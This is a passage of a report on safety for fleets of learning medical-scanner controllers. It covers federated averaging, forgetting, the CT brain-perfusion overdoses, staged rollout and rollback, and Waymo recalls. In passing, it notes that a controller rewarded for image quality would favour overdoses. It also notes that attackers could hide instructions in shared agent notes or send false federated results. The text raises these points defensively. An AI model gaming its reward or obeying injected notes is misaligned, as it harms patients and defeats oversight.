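| Training alone | 85.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% |
| Equal weights | 99.2% | 73.1% | 61.4% |
| Weights proportional to reward | 99.9% | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| FedDIA | 98.5% | 77.4% | 75.1% |

Equal averaging helped in all three layouts. Weighting by reward gave more influence to robots with easy tasks, and the robots in the other two layouts got a worse policy than if they had trained alone. The result for the dense grid is uncertain because the results of robots that trained there alone varied widely between runs. Scanners could have the same problem if hospitals with new machines and cooperative patients reported the highest image quality.

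FedDIA, the group's own method, gives more weight to sites that are still improving, particularly if their task is hard. Each site measures its average reward before and after local training, and the server calculates

score = improvement × (1 + difficulty)

It scales both quantities to between 0 and 1 across the sites and makes each weight proportional to e^score. If the hardest site also improves most, its score is 2 and it counts e² (about 7.4) times as much as a site that has stopped improving. This worked well in simulation but would be slow on patients. Each robot made 200 test runs before and 200 after each round of training. With 20 add-on scans a day, a scanner would need 20 days of testing per round, or 1,200 days for the 60 rounds in the experiment.

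A larger fleet did not always learn faster. Tun and colleagues also tried 40 robots, choosing eight at random to train in each round, so each robot took part in only about a fifth of the rounds. After 60 rounds, equal averaging gave a success rate of 33.2% across five test layouts, compared with 68.7% for the original eight robots.

In medical imaging, a good average score can hide poor results at one hospital. In *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) divided brain tumour scans among four simulated hospitals and altered the images at three of them. They scored the accuracy of the software's tumour outlines from 0 to 1. Federated averaging lowered the mean score from 0.659 with pooled data to 0.640, but the weakest hospital's score fell further, from 0.622 to 0.592. Most of the gap between the best and worst hospitals was already present with pooled data, so central collection would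 not have removed it. The study did not train a separate model on each hospital's data, so it is unclear whether the weakest hospital would have done better alone.

Pooling often helps weaker sites. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that 24 of 25 health centres made better clinical predictions with federated training adapted to each centre than with their own data alone. The centres with the weakest initial results tended to gain most. Before adopting a shared policy, a hospital should still compare it with one trained only on its own data, since the shared policy may not be better there. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) points out that most federated methods focus on expected reward and can obscure rare failures, so the comparison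 should cover bad outcomes as well as averages.

Averaging can also go wrong when the hospitals' data differ in scale. Suppose one hospital's coil produces signals ten times as large as another's. To give similar outputs, the two hospitals' networks may learn weights of 1 and 10. Using the average weight, 5.5, makes the output 5.5 times the proper size at the hospital with strong signals and about half the proper size at the other.

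In *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, Pang, Ni and Zhong (2026) let each site rescale its inputs with its own running mean and variance. This sped up learning on simulated robots with different bodies, but sharing one mean and variance across all sites did not work. On a scanner, local rescaling could amplify the weak signal of a failing coil and hide the fault, so technicians would need to monitor the original values.

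Another remedy is to share only part of the network. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes MRI reconstruction in which all sites share the layers that extract features from the data, while each keeps its own layers for producing the image. A scanner fleet could share the layers for interpreting measurements and let each scanner type keep its own layers for choosing settings. Each version would then need its own safety tests.

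### How new learning erases old skills

A neural network can lose an old skill when it trains on new data, because training changes the same parameters that stored the skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A framework for dynamically training and adapting deep reinforcement learning models*, using software that moves a box through a body scan to find landmarks. The software first learned to find part of the right thigh bone in MRI images of fat. After further training on images of water, it could find the bone in those images but no longer in the images of fat.

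The usual remedy is to keep some old experience and mix it into later training. An agent trained only on water images made large errors on a test set of water and fat images. Training it on fat images as well, with stored experience from the water images, cut the average error by about two-thirds. When the stored images were compressed 27-fold with the best method, the reduction was almost four-fifths and training was far faster. The test used only two kinds of image from ten patients, so it is unclear how much old experience a scanner with hundreds of protocols would need.

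Updates to a shared policy could make it worse for some scanners even as the fleet's average performance improved. Suppose 950 of 1,000 scanners receive a new coil. Nearly all new data would then come from that coil, and nightly training could gradually make the policy worse for the other 50 machines. The same could happen to a rare group of patients, such as small children, if few of them took part in add-on scans. Continuing to train on stored data from earlier scans would help, but if a patient asked for their data to be deleted, the hospital would also have to delete the copies kept for training. Before each release, engineers should test the new version on every scanner type and patient group for which the old one had approval, and reject it if it does clearly worse on any of them.

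### The CT brain-perfusion overdoses

A bad scanner setting can stay in use for a long time even without learning software. In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles introduced a new protocol for CT brain perfusion, a series of X-ray images showing blood flow in people with a suspected stroke. Doctors expected the protocol to provide more useful data, but the hospital had misunderstood a default scanner setting, according to *Hospital error leads to 206 radiation overdoses* in the Los Angeles Times. Every patient scanned this way afterwards received too much radiation.

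In October 2009, FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* reported that 206 patients at one hospital had received radiation overdoses over 18 months. The expected maximum dose was 0.5 gray, a unit of absorbed radiation, but these patients received 3 to 4 gray. The hospital's count later rose above 260, according to *Two more hospitals report CT scan radiation overdoses* in the Los Angeles Times.

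The hospital discovered the error only in August 2009, when a patient reported losing his hair. It then contacted the other patients and learned that about 40% of them, roughly 80 people, had also lost hair without the hospital knowing.

The images did not reveal the overdose, because more radiation makes a CT image clearer. A controller trained to improve image quality would have been rewarded for the overdose, and sharing its experience across a fleet could have spread the setting to other hospitals. Displaying the dose is not a sufficient safeguard. At County-USC, another Los Angeles hospital, the dose was on the screen, but investigators found that nobody had trained the technologists to follow it.

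By October 2010, the FDA knew of about 385 patients at six hospitals who had been overexposed to radiation, according to its update to *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010). The scanners, made by GE and Toshiba, did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the makers' specifications, and the FDA found no evidence that the makers had helped change the protocols. The overexposures therefore did not come from one faulty update reaching many hospitals. The clearest case of shared error was within one hospital, Cedars-Sinai, where a state report found changed settings on three scanners, according to California Healthline's *State Report Faults Cedars-Sinai for CT Scanner Error*.

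A fleet could have spread that error to many other hospitals. Cedars-Sinai gave overdoses to 206 people in about 548 days. At the same rate, 1,000 hospitals would overdose 376 people a day. They would probably notice sooner, but if hair loss took two weeks to appear, about 5,300 patients would have received overdoses by then.

Public warnings didn't stop the problem everywhere. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that Cabell Huntington Hospital in West Virginia overexposed patients between October 2009 and November 2010, mostly after the FDA's first notice. In one case, the dose was 5.6 times the device guideline, and GE said a technician had raised it by hand. In a connected fleet, the maker could withdraw a bad setting from every scanner without waiting for each hospital to act on a letter, but only an interlock could prevent the manual error.

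The FDA advised hospitals to have a radiologist and a physicist approve any change to a default protocol. It also suggested 1 gray on the scanner's standard dose index as a reasonable alert level for brain perfusion. The same approach makes sense for learned policies, which can change a protocol as much as a person can. Hospitals should review each update as they would a new protocol, and check dose or heating especially carefully when an update makes the images look better.

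### How far a bad update travels

A common-mode failure is one fault that affects many machines because they share its cause. If a fleet installs the same faulty policy everywhere, the number of examinations it affects is

scanners × examinations per day × days until someone stops it

If a faulty controller were released to 1,000 scanners, each performing 20 examinations a day, and the fault took five days to detect, it would affect 100,000 examinations. Releasing it to ten scanners first would reduce that to 1,000. If the fault harmed one patient in 1,000, the full release would injure about 100 people and the smaller one about one.

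Some faults would take longer than five days to detect. A scanner that stops working attracts attention within minutes, but a policy that hides small tumours might run for three months before later diagnoses revealed a pattern. By then, the full fleet would have performed 1.8 million examinations.

Faults also take longer to find in a small release. If a fault harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that nobody is harmed in the first 1,000 examinations. By the rule of three, ten scanners would need about 3,000 examinations, or 15 days, for a 95% chance of seeing a case. If only 5% of the fleet has an old coil that triggers the fault, there is about a 60% chance that ten scanners chosen at random will include none with that coil. The first group should therefore include every scanner type and a wide range of patients.

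### Faulty and malicious contributions

A faulty site can also degrade the policy that all sites share. Tun and colleagues made one of their eight robots move at random during training to simulate a motor failure. When the robots' contributions were weighted equally, the average success rate across the five test layouts fell from 68.7% to 55.0%. The rate fell from 61.4% to 33.6% in the dense grid, where the faulty robot had trained, but stayed at 99% in the empty arena, so a fleet that checked only its easiest sites would have missed the damage.

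FedDIA was unaffected, averaging 75.6%. Weighting by reward reached 67.0%, much better than equal weights, because the broken robot earned little reward. But the same method had worked very badly for the robots in the dense grid when nothing was broken, so a good result in one test is not enough to choose an averaging method.

The broken robot's reported results were still accurate, but an attacker who had taken over a hospital's computer could send false ones. In FedDIA's formula, a site that reported a very low starting reward and an enormous improvement would get a score of 2 and push the other scores close to zero. Among eight sites, it would then have 7.4/(7.4 + 7), or about half, of the weight in the average. The server should therefore check claimed improvements with its own tests rather than rely on the sites' figures.

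Robust aggregation limits the influence of extreme contributions. The simplest version replaces the mean with the median. If five hospitals propose raising the flip angle by 1°, 1°, 2°, 2° and 60°, the mean is 13.2° but the median is 2°. The server can also cap how far any one site moves the policy in a round.

Using the median suppresses extreme values whether they come from a faulty hospital or an unusual one. If the tenth hospital in the earlier example really needs a reduction of 8°, its value has no effect on the median, which is even worse for that hospital than using the average. Taking a separate median for each scanner type would help if each type has enough sites. The method also fails when most contributions share the same error, for example after a software update that records every flip angle as half its true value. Encryption that gives the server only the combined parameters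 also makes it harder to identify which site sent a bad set.

Shared notes need similar protection. A false note could cause agents at many hospitals to write poor sequences, and an attacker could hide instructions in what looks like a technical tip. Agents should treat notes as suggestions to test, and no note should be able to change an interlock.

### Release and rollback

A digital signature lets a scanner confirm who issued an update and that nobody has altered it since. The server can also use signatures to check where contributions came from. A signature does not show that an update is safe, since authorised staff can sign a bad policy, just as authorised staff at Cedars-Sinai introduced a bad protocol. The signed file should include the policy's version number and the scanner types it suits. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known fault, or a hospital could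 load a policy meant for another machine.

After the tests described earlier, a new version could reach a fleet of 1,000 scanners in stages. The last column uses the same rule and assumes that staff recognise harm when it happens.

| Scanners with the new version | Days | Examinations | Harm likely to appear at least once (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, covering every type | 15 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
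| 100 | 15 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 900 | 15 | 270,000 | 1 in 90,000 |

The remaining 100 scanners would keep the previous version for comparison. Suppose the new version raises the share of examinations that staff repeat from 2% to 3%. On the first day of the last stage, staff would repeat about 540 of 18,000 examinations with the new version and 40 of 2,000 with the old one, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Without the comparison group, staff might blame a busy week or an unusual set of patients for the increase. The 100 scanners should be chosen at random within each scanner type, and they should not stay on the previous version if it has a known safety fault.

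Each scanner should store the last approved version of the policy so that it can switch back without a network connection. Any hospital should be able to switch its own scanners back immediately, while an automatic alarm could pause the release everywhere. The rollback has to restore everything that changed with the policy, including the values used to rescale its inputs and any notes its agents read. Staff should rehearse the rollback on a phantom, because pairing new software with an old policy could create another fault.

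Reinstalling the old policy does not remove the bad data that caused the problem. With central collection, engineers can delete the faulty records and retrain. In federated learning, every site starts each round from the shared average, so an error from round 10 has influenced all the parameters by round 15. It is safest to return to the version saved after round 9 and repeat the later rounds without the faulty site. If agents have written new notes that rely on a false one, someone has to find and remove those too.

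An old policy may also no longer suit the scanner. If a hospital has replaced a coil since that policy was in use, a rollback could apply settings learned for the old coil to the new one. In that case, the scanner should return to its standard protocol until engineers have tested a policy for the new hardware.

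## What self-driving car fleets show, and where the comparison fails

Walker-Samuel compared fleets of learning scanners with self-driving cars, which already carry passengers and run on shared software. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo owns the cars and usually fixes a software defect with an update, but it still files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Each report describes the fault, how many cars it affected, and when it was found and fixed.

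### How car fleets learn

Elon Musk popularised the term "fleet learning" in 2016 press releases about Tesla's Autopilot, according to Robohub. The cars send the experience they gather to a central system of remote computers, where most of the learning happens.

Waymo's recall reports fit this pattern. Each software release is in effect a frozen policy, which the reports identify by its release date, and Waymo knows which version each car has. Its monitoring can pick up minor events, such as a car slowing to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then driving past it. Waymo tests urgent fixes, then sends them to the fleet in stages. Before expanding, it runs trials on closed courses and phased tests on public roads.

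None of the reports describes a car that changes its own policy between releases or tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre in traffic to learn from the result. Cars have learned by trial and error in small experiments. In 2018, the British company Wayve trained a car to follow a lane using the same learning method as BlochGame, with a safety driver who took over whenever the car went wrong. This is closer to training a scanner on a volunteer than to training it on patients during their scans. Car fleets are therefore a good precedent for pooling data and releasing tested versions, but not for trial-and-error learning on the public.

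### Two cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither crash caused injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. The fault affected 444 cars. Waymo began sending out corrected software nine days after the crashes and finished 23 days after that.

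This is a small but clear example of a common-mode failure. If human drivers each had an independent 1% chance of hitting such a truck, the chance of two in a row hitting it would be 1 in 10,000. But if cars share a program that always misjudges the truck, every car that meets it in the same way will crash.

Restricting the policy across the fleet would have been a better defence against the second crash than faster learning, because a fleet can share a restriction within seconds, while engineers need days to correct and test a policy. If an interlock stops a scan or a patient is hurt, other scanners of the same type could be blocked from using that scan's combination of settings until someone has reviewed it. A false alarm would do little harm, since the standard protocol would still be available.

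### The school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended. With these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past the flashing lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

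The release reached much of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, began sending out a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations by then but had caused no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

The fault came from a combination of old and new software, so a test of the new predictions alone could have missed it. A scanner could fail in the same way. Suppose an old rule shortens the scan when a patient is restless, and an update makes the movement detector more sensitive. The detector might pass its own tests, but the rule would now shorten scans for patients who were only breathing deeply. Engineers need to test the whole system after each update, including the parts they have not changed.

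Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that certain updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new version, since the rollout began that day and took almost two weeks. A hospital should likewise check the version number on its own scanner rather than rely on an announcement that a fleet update has begun.

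The delay cannot explain all the incidents, because most of those in NHTSA's first investigation occurred after the rollout had finished (NHTSA, 2026). In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

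In at least one later case, a person gave the car a wrong answer, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then contacted a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives driverless cars information or advice, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

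On a scanner, a remote expert should be able to stop a scan or switch it to the standard protocol, but not override a safety stop alone. If the controller stops because the patient's record may show an implant, for example, someone in the building should speak to the patient and check the record. No one should be able to switch off an interlock remotely.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

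*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, and one stalled car contributed to a 40-minute delay for an ambulance.

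Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. They can easily handle 600 requests an hour. If demand jumps to 1,800 an hour, the backlog reaches 600 requests after one hour, and the next car to request help has to wait half an hour. Waymo would not tell the city its ratio of remote operators to cars, so the real numbers are unknown.

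Robohub describes systems in which robots outnumber their human helpers by at least ten to one and designers measure success as total reward relative to the amount of human help. This measure favors a small support team on an average day but doesn't account for a day when every robot needs help. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," the safety researcher Philip Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

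Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark traffic signals. It also told the city that it had increased training for hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The company had set up the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but a safeguard that works for a fleet of 50 machines can fail for a fleet of 800.

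A scanner fleet could have a similar surge if a shared server failed or an update made every controller uncertain. If a scanner gets no answer within a few seconds, it should therefore return to its standard protocol without needing the network. Before enlarging a fleet, engineers should disconnect all its scanners from the server at once, outside clinical hours, and check that each one does this. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile-phone networks. The scanners' backup connection should therefore not depend on the same equipment as the main one.

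### Limiting where the software may operate

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which means they handle all the driving without a human ready to take over, but only in specified areas or conditions. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. When a fault appears, the company can narrow this domain while it works on a repair.

Waymo did so in April 2026 after an empty car on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected floodwater, slowed down and drove on. That day, Waymo used map changes and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists these restrictions as the interim remedy for all 3,791 recalled cars.

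| Fault | Cars recalled | Response | Time since first known event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging a towed truck | 444 | New software | 9 days to start, 32 to finish |
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | New software | 44 days to start, 56 to finish |
| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | Narrower operating conditions | Same day |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, then new software | 66 days to start the software update, 79 to finish |

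The last fault in the table recurred after a software update. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in a single day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving, but that its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November.

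On 11 November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

These cases suggest that it is much faster to restrict a policy than to repair it, and that a repair should not restore full permission immediately. For a scanner, the approved conditions could be a list that software checks before each examination:

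- adult knee, with no known implant
- weight measured that day
- one of the tested receiver coils
- no injection or procedure during the scan
- a technologist in the control room

The maker or the hospital should be able to remove a permitted use within minutes, but adding one should require a tested release. After a repair, the affected use could resume on a few scanners before the rest of the fleet.

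Fleet-wide changes are harder to make on scanners because many hospitals own them. Waymo owned every car in these recalls, so it could change them all without contacting anyone else. The recalls grew with the fleet, from 444 cars in February 2024 to 1,212 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and 4,488 in November 2026. A fleet of 4,488 scanners might belong to a thousand hospitals with different contracts, network rules and maintenance schedules. If the maker cannot restrict every scanner the day it finds a fault, it should not release the same policy to all of them.

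### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives earlier company figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

Safety comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers divide the cars' crashes by the distance driven and compare the result with an estimated human rate. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles and the cars had 0.8, the reduction would be 1 − 0.8/4 = 80%. The human rate is hard to estimate for the same kinds of road, weather and traffic. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a robotaxi records nearly everything. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, but the company calculated these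 figures itself and has an interest in the result.

The 91% reduction is probably real, because the benchmark would have to be about 11 times too high for the true rate to equal that of human drivers. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by December 2025, and Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths over that distance would be consistent with a rate of up to 3 per 100 million miles.

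Crash rates also omit many of the failures described above. The school-bus recall involved 12 citations and no collisions, and delaying an ambulance does not add to a car's crash count. Similarly, a learned scanner policy could reduce burns and repeat scans but cause more tumours to be missed, so a hospital would need to report these outcomes separately.

Old and new settings are easier to compare on a scanner than in a car, because a hospital can scan the same patient with both, whereas a car cannot drive through the same junction twice in identical traffic.

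### Safety cases and incident reports

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the add-on knee scan, one claim might be that exploration causes no more burns than the standard protocol. The evidence for this could include interlock tests, the patient's measured weight, checks for implants and a follow-up call. Each depends on its own assumptions, for example that the scale is accurate or that the patient answers the phone.

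The school-bus fault shows why a safety case needs updating along with the software. The feature for priority vehicles had not changed, but the predictions it relied on had. For each scanner update, engineers should list every claim that depends on the changed part and treat each claim as unproven until they retest it.

Regulators also need to hear about failures quickly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed its mandatory report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The reporting order covers crashes, so it does not require companies to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

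US device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. For a learning scanner, five days would be a better limit, and the rule should also cover near misses: settings the interlock blocked, failed returns to the standard protocol, and missed findings that staff trace to the controller. Each report should include the policy version so investigators can see whether the same fault has occurred at several hospitals.

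Other hospitals should see these reports too. After the power cut, San Francisco could not find out where each car had stopped or for how long, because Waymo had asked the state to keep the details confidential. A scanner maker might likewise treat its records of interlock stops as a trade secret. Hospitals should require access to the reports in their contracts, since they cannot judge an update without knowing how it has performed elsewhere.

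### Where scanners have it easier

A stopped car can block a road, an ambulance or another robotaxi. In San Francisco, some stalled Waymo cars blocked each other, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might have to free them in a particular order. By contrast, if an add-on scan stops, the radio pulses and gradients switch off, and the patient can usually leave.

The scanner room is also more predictable than a street, because staff control who enters, check for metal and position the patient. Human bodies still vary enormously, but the controller has fewer kinds of sudden event to handle. If something does go wrong, a technologist in the control room can reach the patient in seconds, while a stranded car may have to wait for a field team.

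This advantage shrinks when a whole fleet stops. If one update shuts down all three of a hospital's MRI scanners, someone with a suspected spinal-cord injury may have to travel elsewhere for a scan. The safe response is therefore to stop learning and continue with the standard protocol, provided the scanner still works.

### Where scanners have it harder

After the Phoenix crashes, Waymo knew within minutes or hours that something had gone wrong. A tumour that a scan misses can go unnoticed for years, and when it is found, staff may blame the disease's growth rather than the scan.

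Suppose hospitals scan 100,000 people under a new policy, and 500 of them have a small tumour. The standard protocol would have missed 50 of these tumours, but the new policy misses 75. If 40% of missed tumours are found within a year, the hospitals would learn of about 30 instead of the expected 20. If the new policy were no worse than the standard protocol, chance would still produce 30 or more about 2% of the time. So after a year, with 25 extra tumours missed, the hospitals would have reason to investigate but no proof that the new policy was worse, even if they knew the expected number exactly.

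People outside the company can also notice a self-driving car's mistakes. School buses carry cameras, police issue citations, and San Francisco residents called the city about stalled cars. But nobody outside the scanner room can see that an image fails to show a lesion, so a hospital has to arrange its own independent checks. Besides completing random scans and following up patients whose scans were normal, it could have a second radiologist read a sample.

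The data also differ. If a car predicts that a truck will turn left, its sensors show a few seconds later whether the truck did. Every trip therefore supplies millions of predictions with their correct answers, without anyone labelling them. A scanner receives no such answer about a tumour it failed to show. Pooling a million scans does not solve this problem if nobody knows which patients had the disease, so a scanner fleet would learn less from each hour of routine use than a car fleet does.

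### Scans that cannot safely stop

Some examinations depend on an injection that staff cannot easily repeat. In a liver scan, a contrast agent reaches the arteries and some tumours about 35 seconds after injection. These tumours may stand out only briefly before the rest of the liver takes up the agent too. If the controller pauses for 20 seconds, the scanner misses that period. The patient may then need a second dose or another visit, and repeating a CT scan also exposes them to more radiation.

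A controller can cause the same problem without pausing. The centre of k-space carries most of an image's contrast, so the image mainly shows the tissue as it was when the scanner measured the centre. If a 20-second acquisition starts 25 seconds after injection and the scanner measures the centre halfway through, the image shows the liver at 35 seconds. If the controller leaves the centre until the end, the image shows the liver at 45 seconds, when the tumour may have faded, even though the scanner has measured the same lines in the same time.

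Hospitals should therefore lock the settings before the injection and keep them locked until the scanner has acquired the last timed image. If the controller fails during this time, the standard sequence must continue without a gap. An add-on scan would be possible afterwards, but the contrast agent shortens T1 and changes which settings work best. The log would need to record the dose and the time of injection, or the controller might apply what it learned from these scans to patients who had received no injection.

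Stopping can also be dangerous during a procedure. A doctor guiding a catheter with X-rays loses sight of it when the X-rays stop. In focused-ultrasound treatment, doctors heat and destroy tissue while an MRI scanner maps the temperature. If the images stop but the heating continues, nobody can see whether healthy tissue is getting too hot, so the system must switch off the heating before it stops or changes the scan. A robot holding an ultrasound probe can normally respond safely by lifting it, but if a needle is already inside the patient, the doctor can lose sight of it.

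The FDA had such procedures in mind when it objected to an automatic stop for MRI heating. The right response depends on what the doctor is doing, and a controller whose only input is images may lack that information. Hospitals should not train controllers live during these procedures, and any frozen policy should have a fallback that keeps standard images on the screen until the doctor has made the instrument safe.
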